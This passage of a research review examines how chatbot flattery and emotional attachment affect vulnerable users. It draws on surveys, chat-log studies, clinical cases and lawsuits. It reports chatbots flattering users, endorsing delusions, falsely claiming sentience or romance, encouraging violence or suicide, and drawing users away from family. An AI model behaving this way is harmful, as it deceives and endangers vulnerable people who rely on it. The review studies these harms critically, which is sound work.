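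The study supports the idea that troubled adolescents are more likely to become attached. It does not show that they are easier to influence, because both chatbots gave similar advice and nobody measured whether the adolescents would follow it. No published experiment appears to have given adolescents and adults the same flattering replies and compared the effects. Some survey results give reason for concern, though. Only 35% of the children in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, younger participants trusted the friend-like chatbot slightly more (a correlation with age of −0.15).

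Common Sense Media has also tested the companion apps Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. Its 2025 report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, says they readily produced sexual material and dangerous advice, including a recipe for napalm from one companion. In a presentation on the report, Robb adds that Meta's AI companions pretended to be real people and helped teenagers plan dangerous activities. Neither account says how often this happened or whether adults got safer answers. The tests show that an adolescent who trusts one of these apps could come to serious harm, but they don't show that adolescents trust the apps more than adults do.

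### Lonely and isolated people

There is better evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots, mainly from Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn's 12-month study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and that 26% to 30% of respondents to each survey had recently used chatbots socially.

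Emotional isolation and chatbot use each predicted a small rise in the other, but the researchers measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt less connected used chatbots more four months later. The evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely. Breakups, house moves and other major events did not predict more chatbot use, so they are less likely to explain the link.

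Other studies suggest that loneliness changes how people use chatbots more than how much they use them. In the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, people with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use the app mainly for companionship. They also confided in it more (a coefficient of −0.10 for network size) but did not use it more intensively. Single people, however, were less likely than others to use it mainly for companionship.

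Most companion users are not cut off from other people either. For *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China, recruited mainly through online communities for companion users. About 45% saw family or friends face to face at least five days a week, and only 12% did not see them at all in a typical week. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were more informative predictors.

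What a person wants from the chatbot may matter too. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial found that Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But people who wanted more social connection saw Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with people. The desire for connection was not randomly assigned, so people who wanted more of it may also have differed in other ways.

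None of these studies tested whether flattery influences lonely people more. In the closest test, the three-week flattery trial by Ibrahim's team, the strength of people's social networks made no significant difference to the main effects. Researchers also haven't directly tested whether lonely people suffer more from bad advice, though this is reasonable to expect because they have fewer friends to correct it.

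### People with anxious attachment

Psychologists also use "attachment" to mean a person's general style in close relationships. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) describes the two dimensions they usually measure in adults, attachment anxiety and avoidance. People high in anxiety fear rejection and crave closeness, while people high in avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness and keep their distance. People low in both are securely attached.

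A chatbot that never rejects anyone should appeal to people with an anxious attachment style. It might also suit people with an avoidant style, because it offers company without demanding anything. According to *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, a conceptual paper, studies have found that people with either style are more likely to engage emotionally with AI and to see it as a reliable source of support. If so, insecure attachment in general may matter more than anxious attachment.

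This research concerns who becomes attached, and much of it relies on people describing themselves at a single point in time. Studies can also mistake other kinds of distress for anxious attachment. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who had experienced more emotional abuse were more dependent on AI, and that anxiety accounted for a small part of the link. The researchers suggest that these adolescents may look to AI for reassurance, but they did not measure attachment style.

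No experiment discussed here compared how anxious and secure people respond to the same flattery. Such an experiment would also need to let people ask follow-up questions, because someone who fears rejection might ask a chatbot five times whether a friend is angry with them and receive five flattering replies, while a secure person would receive one.

### People with depression

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, analysed a spring 2025 survey of 20,847 people, about 10% of whom used AI every day. They measured depression with the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms. Among daily users, 32% scored at least 10, compared with 26% of everyone else. Daily users had 29% higher odds of reaching that score after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics.

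The link was strongest at ages 45 to 64, where daily users had 54% higher odds, and it was also significant at ages 25 to 44. It was not significant among people aged 18 to 24, the youngest group in the survey. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the link was strongest among younger users.

Because the survey took place only once, it cannot show whether AI use makes people depressed or depressed people use AI more. Something else, such as losing a job, could also cause both. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher for depression, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI use were causing depression, the heaviest users would probably have been the most depressed, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that they were. The link held after the researchers accounted for social media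 use. It appeared for personal use of AI but not for work or school, which would make sense if unhappy people were looking for comfort. But "personal use" could mean anything from planning a holiday to confiding in a companion chatbot.

Depression is much more strongly linked to dependence on AI than to how often people use it or what they use it for. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no significant link between how often students used AI and depressive symptoms. Those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms (a coefficient of 0.04), but so did those who used it for programming (0.06). *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* found a correlation of 0.32 between dependence on AI and depression among medical students. Part of that correlation may arise because measures of dependence often include questions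 about distress, which depressed people feel more of anyway.

These surveys suggest that depression and dependence on AI tend to occur together, which at most supports the first kind of vulnerability. They did not measure flattery or its influence. Depressed people could still suffer more from the same influence, because of what they might ask a chatbot to agree with. A chatbot's agreement usually carries little risk when someone writes that their manager is unfair, but much more when they write that their family would be better off without them.

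### People prone to psychosis

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually involving delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. It most often begins in the late teens or twenties. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 846 had used generative AI. The study grouped these users by their answers to a screening questionnaire about unusual experiences and the distress they caused.

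| Answer | Elevated risk (241 people) | Low risk (605 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Sees AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Sees AI as a romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| AI can reveal that "I am a special, unique, or powerful person" | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| AI provides facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% |

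This is the clearest evidence that any of these groups is more likely to become attached. People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but far more of them used it heavily and gave it a personal role. The last two rows seem to suggest that AI also influences them more, but may only reflect beliefs they already held. Someone who believes others are plotting against them will probably discuss this with a chatbot, and may take even a cautious answer as confirmation. Buck and Maheux did not see the conversations, so they cannot tell whether the chatbots agreed.

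The "elevated risk" label is also broad, covering 28% of the people surveyed. Far fewer will ever develop a psychotic illness, and only a clinician can establish whether someone is at high risk. The argument that the same influence would harm these people more is strong in principle, since a false belief that passes in one person may become a delusion in another, but the evidence for it comes mainly from clinical cases.

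### Older people

Older adults in the United States are less likely than young adults to get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Older people who do use chatbots for company may be less lonely as a result. Chen, Yang and Chang's *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. The 168 who used AI for companionship scored about 1.2 points lower on a short loneliness scale than the others. The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively few social ties and 0.7 among people with relatively many.

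Among the companionship users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. The study therefore gives no reason to treat all older users as vulnerable, but emotional dependence may be a warning sign. Because it was another one-time survey, it can't rule out that people who were already less lonely were more willing to try the technology.

Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of flattery, and their results for older people in general may not apply to people with dementia. Someone with memory problems may find it harder to check what a chatbot tells them, or to notice that it has agreed with everything they said. Testing this would require measuring both users' memory and how much particular replies influence them.

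### Almost anyone, or a small group?

Some findings suggest that almost anyone can be susceptible to flattery. It changed ordinary adults' judgement in the experiments on quarrels, and it misled even an ideal reasoner in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues. Other findings suggest that it is dangerous mainly for a few people. Most heavy ChatGPT users in the study by Phang and colleagues showed few signs of emotional involvement, and millions of people use chatbots without losing touch with reality.

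These findings partly concern different outcomes, since flattery could make most people slightly too sure of themselves and still cause delusions in very few. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that delusions arise when a user's vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's flattery and fabrications. The factors they list include loneliness, stress and lack of sleep, which can affect anyone for a time. The patient Treuer and Incze describe had no psychiatric history, but she was sleeping badly and under strain at home. People may therefore move in and out of the vulnerable group.

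Cases among people with no psychiatric history do not show that everyone is equally at risk, because a large low-risk group can have more crises than a small high-risk one. Suppose that 5% of a million users have a 10 in 100,000 chance of a crisis caused by a chatbot, and the other 95% have a 1 in 100,000 chance. The 50,000 high-risk users would have 5 crises and the other 950,000 would have 9.5, or about two thirds of the total. Buck and Maheux's survey has a similar pattern. Of the 32 people who saw AI as a romantic partner, 16 were at low risk of psychosis.

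A small effect on many people can also matter as much as a large effect on a few. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 10% of American adults, or 100,000 in every million, use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Suppose flattery stops 2% of those 100,000, or 2,000 people, from making an apology they would otherwise have made. Suppose also that 1,000 of the 100,000 are highly vulnerable, and that flattery causes a psychiatric crisis in 2% of them, or 20 people. The total harm from each is the same if one crisis is as bad as 100 lost apologies. Most people would probably consider a crisis worse than that, although some of the apologies might have saved a marriage or a friendship.

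Experiments are much better at detecting the lost apologies than the crises. With these invented numbers, one in 5,000 people who seek support would have a crisis, so a trial with 1,364 participants, the size of the three-week flattery trial, would probably not record any. Researchers have to look for crises in clinical records, chat logs and court documents.

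## Delusions, suicide and violence: what the severe cases show

The DSM-5, the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Under this definition, how firmly a person holds a belief matters more than how strange it is. A man who thinks he has founded a new branch of mathematics is mistaken if he gives up the idea once someone shows him the error, but he may have a delusion if no evidence can change his mind.

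A flattering chatbot makes it hard to judge whether a belief is a delusion, because it may never give the user any conflicting evidence. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) cites a press report about a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot. The New York Times reported in 2025 that he believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough until a different company's chatbot told him it was almost certainly false. By the manual's definition he may never have had a delusion, although the belief consumed weeks of his life.

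### Why "AI psychosis" is a disputed label

Journalists often call such cases "AI psychosis". Most people in the reported cases have delusions but not the hallucinations that psychosis can also involve, so some researchers prefer "AI delusions" or "AI-associated delusions". *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a literature review, points out that "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence so far cannot show that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

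The label may also cover several different conditions. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list four:

- a psychotic illness that would have developed anyway, in which AI supplies the theme
- psychosis that stress connected with AI sets off in a vulnerable person
- a strongly held idea that flattery reinforces, but that falls short of psychosis
- a mood disorder, such as mania, with delusions about AI

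Existing reports aren't enough to tell these apart reliably. Tong and colleagues still call the phenomenon "AI-induced psychosis". They explain that they don't mean "induced" causally, but the name invites the causal reading they want to avoid.

People have long worked new technology into their delusions. A paper from 1919 described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had similar beliefs about radio, television and satellites. Delusions about chatbots could be just the latest example, though a chatbot, unlike a radio, can answer the user, agree that they are under surveillance and suggest who is responsible.

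### A madness of two

*Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is a rare condition in which one person passes a delusion on to another, often someone who defers to them. Dohnány and colleagues propose that something similar can happen with a chatbot. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more certain and repeats it more forcefully. That message becomes part of the text the chatbot responds to, which makes stronger agreement more likely even if the chatbot doesn't believe anything.

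To show that such a loop can occur, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini play both user and chatbot in 300 conversations of ten turns. Each began with a user who suspected that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six characters, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia in one party's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message, with a coefficient of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

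This shows that conversations can escalate in both directions, but it doesn't show that people's beliefs do. A language model playing a worried employee tends to continue whatever pattern it finds in the text, while a real employee might close the app and ask a colleague about the lunch. Dohnány and colleagues call much of their account speculative. They also suggest that as chatbots become ubiquitous, their apparent impartiality and knowledge may influence most people more than their companionship does. The ideal reasoner that Chandra and colleagues simulated also spiralled without any attachment.

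### Nineteen chat logs

The most detailed evidence from real conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The study uses the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Two people's logs make up almost half of the messages.

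About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half had long discussions about AI being sentient. Some designed rituals or coded greetings to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. Jared Moore, who led the study, said that some users think they have found "a uniquely conscious chatbot" (Stanford University, 2026).

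The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a message might contain, such as a chatbot's claim to have feelings or a user's suicidal thoughts. The codes covered flattery, relationships, delusions, mental health and risk of harm. A Gemini model read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. Most codes needed a score of at least 7 to count as a match, and the most sensitive ones needed at least 9. People checked 560 of the decisions and agreed with 78%.

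The codes vary widely around that average. The table shows how often some of them appeared in chatbots' messages, averaged across users, and how many of the model's matches the human raters confirmed.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Matches that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
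| Summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed friendship | 10.8% | 1 of 6 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |

The findings on praise, sentience and romance are therefore fairly reliable, but the model seems to have identified friendship and grand significance far too often.

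#### How much flattery there was

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of flattery. The preprint's introduction gives a figure of more than 80%, but the lower figure appears in both its results and the later summary by Moore and colleagues, which accompanies the published version.

Even 70% is hard to interpret, because the researchers counted ordinary encouragement and accurate summaries as well as excessive praise. In the ELEPHANT benchmark, models validated the user in 72% of replies to everyday requests for advice. The two studies measured different things, but a high rate of affirmation evidently doesn't distinguish a delusional conversation from a normal one.

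The content of the flattery may be more unusual. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The researchers often saw chatbots restate and extend a user's idea, then tell the user that they were unique and the idea had great implications. Someone who hears this about their new theory of physics has a reason to spend the night working on it.

#### Bonds with the chatbot

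All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot. The preprint says in one place that all of them expressed romantic interest, but elsewhere it says 15 did, as does the later summary. Both figures could be correct, since 15 users expressed romantic interest in at least five messages.

These expressions are weaker evidence of attachment than they seem. One user thanked the chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for", which counted as friendship, but a remark like that does not show that someone would be distressed to lose the chatbot. The users who feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot clearly would have been distressed.

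After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. The preprint also describes these figures as odds ratios, which multiply the odds rather than the probability. An odds ratio of 7.4 would raise a 30% chance to 76%, for example. The pattern fits a chatbot that mirrors affection, but users often express romantic interest during romantic role play, when the chatbot was likely to continue the romance anyway.

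Messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, also preceded more than twice as much further conversation as other messages did. The researchers estimated this with the equation

log(messages remaining) = *b*₀ + *b*₁·*C* + *b*₂·*F*

where *C* is 1 if the message contains romantic interest and 0 if it does not, and *F* is the fraction of the conversation already completed. They then converted *b*₁ into a ratio of remaining lengths.

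Including *F* makes it hard to tell whether romance keeps people talking, as the result seems to show. Halfway through, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left, and a conversation of 100 has 50 left. Comparing messages at the same relative position therefore mostly means comparing the total lengths of their conversations. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romance could have prolonged the conversations, or that long conversations could have given romance more time to develop.

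#### What chatbots did in a crisis

Two researchers read every message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed that 69 expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 expressed violent ones. They then looked at how the chatbots responded. The percentages overlap because a chatbot could respond in more than one way.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
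|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or assisted harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The preprint's text gives 17% as the rate at which chatbots encouraged violence, but its figure and the later summary give 33.3%. The lower number may be an error, since it is close to the rate at which chatbots *discouraged* violence. The higher number is also uncertain, because when people checked ten messages that the model had marked as encouraging or assisting violence, they agreed about only three. Only two users expressed violent thoughts in five or more messages, and only three expressed suicidal thoughts in that many, so the percentages mostly describe a few individuals.

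One of those exchanges shows how attachment and flattery might combine. A user who was attached to his AI girlfriend believed that an AI company had killed her, and so wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, but it also encouraged him by endorsing retribution if he still wanted it afterwards.

The same user also believed he was being watched, and he died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. He may have been ill before he became attached to it, but the researchers had no diagnoses for the participants.

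#### Why the logs cannot show that attachment caused the delusions

The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, and everyone in the sample expressed some bond with a chatbot. The study therefore has no comparison group of unattached users or of users without delusions.

If, say, 90% of people who exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot say something affectionate to it, then about 17 of the 19 users would have done so even if affection had nothing to do with their delusions. To test this, researchers would need the logs of equally heavy users who stayed well. The way people entered the study adds to the problem, because those who blame a chatbot for their troubles are more likely to send in their logs, and journalists are more likely to report a dramatic romance.

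Moore and colleagues concluded from reading the logs that belief in a sentient chatbot played a key role in keeping people engaged and led to other delusions. This may be true for some of them. One user grew attached to a character in a screenplay they were writing, had the chatbot play the part, and fell in love after it produced love letters. But another user's trouble began when the chatbot gave an erroneous explanation of physics. The user concluded that they had invented a way to see into the future, and the chatbot flattered them for deciding to notify space agencies.

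In their short descriptions of the 19 cases, the researchers list romantic attachment as a main theme in three and pseudoscientific theories in nine, but never both in the same case. In many cases, then, the chatbot seems to have flattered users' ideas more than it expressed romantic interest in them, although those users may also have grown fond of it.

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through such spirals. Many said they had started with practical tasks. Some came to see the chatbot as an "intellectual authority", and some became attached without looking for a relationship. If they remembered the order of events correctly, attachment often developed during the spiral, so in those cases it could not have started the spiral, though it might have made leaving harder.

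### Who influenced whom

A second study of the same 19 people, *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested whether the chatbots influenced the users or merely echoed them. In its model, each delusional message gives later messages a push towards delusion, which fades with every turn. For a user's message, the model is

log-odds of delusion = α + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂

Here α is the user's starting tendency, *z*₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and *z*₂ is the influence of the user's own. The β values set how much each influence counts. A matching equation describes the chatbot's messages.

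The researchers fitted the model to the logs with and without the chatbot's influence on the user, and the fit was significantly better with it. They then compared all four pathways.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Turns until half the push has faded | Average push, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
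| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, its average effect would raise the chance that a typical user's next message was delusional from about 5% to 7%. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect, raising the chance that its next one was delusional from about 7% to 19%.

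Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep supporting it, even without new prompting from the user. This complicates the usual explanation that the chatbot keeps agreeing with whatever the user says. Training a chatbot to agree less might therefore not be enough unless it could also retract what it had already said.

However, the model estimates influence from the order of messages, and a shared topic could produce much the same pattern. If a user and a chatbot discuss telepathy at length, each message will resemble the one before it, regardless of who is influencing whom. The study also didn't measure attachment, so it can't show whether the chatbot had more effect on users who felt close to it.

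### What clinicians have described

Doctors can examine a patient and ask about drugs, sleep and earlier illness, which the chat logs mostly leave out. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a party. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

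He discussed all this with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. It gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. But it also told him "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next", and suggested ways to publicise his revelations. In the transcript he shared, he didn't ask it to be so supportive. At the hospital, he refused an antipsychotic, citing the chatbot's advice. Doctors detained him, and his care plan banned ChatGPT. He recovered over the following weeks, but he had also stopped taking drugs, started sleeping again and received treatment, so his recovery doesn't show what difference the ban made.

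Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode. The chatbot is more plausibly to blame for his refusal of treatment, since he gave its advice as a reason.

After recovering, the man wrote that he had used AI reliably for years and had come to trust it. As the conversation went on, he "started to feel attached" and began to ignore his family, friends and doctors. By his account, the attachment grew after the trust, when he was already unwell. The attachment may still have harmed him by cutting him off from people who disagreed with the chatbot.

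In an earlier case, published by Pierre and colleagues in 2025, the important bond was with a dead relative. Shah and Morrin describe the patient as a medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD who came to believe she was in contact with the relative through ChatGPT. According to Augustin and colleagues, the chatbot validated her delusional thinking, and she relapsed after stopping antipsychotics and returning to the chatbot. Either change could explain the relapse. Her grief could have made the chatbot's affirmation powerful even if she felt no affection for the chatbot.

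In a third report, a patient developed psychosis after swallowing bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide is toxic and can cause psychosis by itself, so it could explain this case without attachment or flattery. Many other cases come only from the press, including 20 that Morrin and colleagues collected. Reporters can establish what a chatbot wrote, but they usually can't rule out an undiagnosed illness.

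### How common such cases are

Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. PsyPost reports that the search included misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers, Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen, read the notes and judged that 38 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. Worsened delusions were the most common, in 11 patients. Aarhus University's *New research* also lists possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

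The 38 patients are about 0.07% of those whose records the team searched. The true share could be higher, because doctors would rarely have noted chatbot use unless the patient brought it up, or lower, because some patients' delusions might have worsened without a chatbot. Such notes became more common over time, perhaps because more people were using chatbots and more doctors had heard of the problem.

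Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the group, concludes that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, according to Aarhus University. His conclusion is reasonable as a precaution. But all these patients already had a mental illness, and the published figures don't include how many were attached to a chatbot, so the review can't separate the effect of attachment from the effects of flattery or illness.

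OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. The figure comes from an automated analysis of conversations, so it is sensitive to small errors. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, false alarms would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points.

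Even a correct figure would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users with psychosis even if it causes none. The figure does show how many people could be harmed if the chatbot handles such conversations badly.

The same OpenAI report, *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025), estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not publish how many of these users also showed signs of psychosis. A large overlap would at least show that attachment and psychosis tend to occur together.

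### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Moore and colleagues cite two teenage suicides as prominent cases. The lawsuits that followed made many of the teenagers' conversations with chatbots public. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who used Character.AI, died in February 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who used ChatGPT, died in April 2025.

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that her son had talked for months to several of the app's characters, chiefly one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. She said the conversations became romantic and sexual, that he withdrew from ordinary life, and that the company had designed the app to make children dependent on it.

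The messages in the complaint are strong evidence of a bond, but weaker evidence of flattery. When Setzer mentioned suicide in one exchange, the character told him not to talk like that and appealed to their relationship, saying it would die if it lost him. It didn't direct him to anyone who could help. In their last exchange, he wrote about coming home to the character, and it urged him to. Read literally, his message described a lovers' reunion, and the chatbot agreed to it, but a person who knew about the earlier messages might have understood what he meant.

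Character.AI expressed its condolences, announced new safety measures and argued in court that its chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the death. The New York Times reported that a therapist had diagnosed Setzer with anxiety and a mood disorder after he had been using the app for some time. An existing illness could have drawn him to the character, or the relationship could have contributed to the illness. Of the three possible causes, the messages best support the bond, but one side selected those messages.

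Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the chatbot had become his closest confidant, validated his despair, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They quote ChatGPT telling him that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while the chatbot had seen everything.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken its terms of use. These points don't necessarily contradict the parents' account. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and undermine that advice in another, as the chatbots in the 19 logs sometimes did.

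The reply about his brother flattered the relationship itself. If the parents are right about its effect, the bond did harm mainly by keeping Raine from people who might have intervened. That could have happened even if his attachment didn't make each message more convincing. The practical help ChatGPT allegedly gave would be dangerous to a suicidal person whether or not they felt close to it. If OpenAI is right that Raine had earlier suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT did not create the danger, but it could still have affected the outcome.

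### A killing in Connecticut

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had been discussing his suspicions with ChatGPT. Augustin and colleagues, citing press reports, write that he asked it to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT praised his "great eye" and claimed to find references to his mother and to intelligence agencies. When his mother got angry at him for switching off their shared printer, it suggested that her reaction was typical of someone protecting a surveillance device.

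The flattery is easier to see here than in the teenagers' cases, because the chatbot affirmed specific false beliefs Soelberg held about his mother, whom he later killed. There are also signs of the other two causes. Soelberg had named the chatbot Bobby and treated it as a friend, and the press reported that he had a history of mental health crises. Paranoid people sometimes attack relatives without encouragement, so nobody can say whether he would have killed her without the chatbot. But its replies gave him what looked like independent confirmation that she was part of a plot.

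Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that it would review the filings.

### The suits against OpenAI

A month earlier, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project had filed seven suits against OpenAI. Moore and colleagues report that the allegations included dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 American states and territories wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

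Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe conversations in which the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

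A family suing a company over a death has to connect the product to that death, so it matters a great deal whether the person was already ill and what the chatbot's replies added. The states mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public about safety. They might be able to prove that from the company's statements and the chatbot's behaviour, without establishing how much attachment, flattery or earlier illness contributed to any particular case.

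## Countermeasures in design and law

Developers can try to reduce the harm from flattery and attachment by changing what a chatbot writes, telling users about it, or limiting who may use it and for how long. A measure can work as intended and still fail to prevent most of the harm. For example, someone who takes more breaks still returns to a chatbot that flatters them as much as before.

The table sorts the main measures by the part of the problem on which they act.

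| Measure | What it acts on | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less flattering replies | How much flattery users get | Large reductions in tests on models, but no tests with attached users | Replies may seem colder |
| Fewer claims of feeling, no romance | The attachment itself | A friendlier manner caused modest attachment in a month-long trial | Less enjoyment, and grief for people who already have a bond |
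| Referral to other people | The loss of outside disagreement | No known trial of whether users follow the suggestion | Can feel like rejection |
| Labels and reminders that the chatbot is AI | The effect of each reply | Labels did not make messages less persuasive | May distress lonely users |
| Break prompts | The length of exposure | Very little | Interruption |
| Warnings about flattery | The effect of each reply | Partial protection in a simulation | Less trust in honest replies |
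| A choice of personality | Flattery and attachment | More people chose a flattering chatbot than any other | May increase both |
| Age limits | All of these, for minors | No known results on harm | Loss of comfort, and age checks for adults |

### Reducing flattery at the source

If a chatbot rarely flatters users, attachment has little flattery to amplify. The simplest way to reduce flattery is to instruct the model not to flatter. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared this with having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it.

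The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, first tested whether phrasing affects flattery. They generated 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and had a model turn each one into ten statements. Some asserted or denied the claim. Others began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", or attributed the opinion to "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times, and two models scored the replies for flattery from 0 to 15.

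Questions drew almost no flattery, while statements drew more, especially when the user sounded certain. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a neutral question contains no opinion for the reply to agree with. But the scoring can't explain why "I am convinced" drew more flattery than a plain assertion of the same claim.

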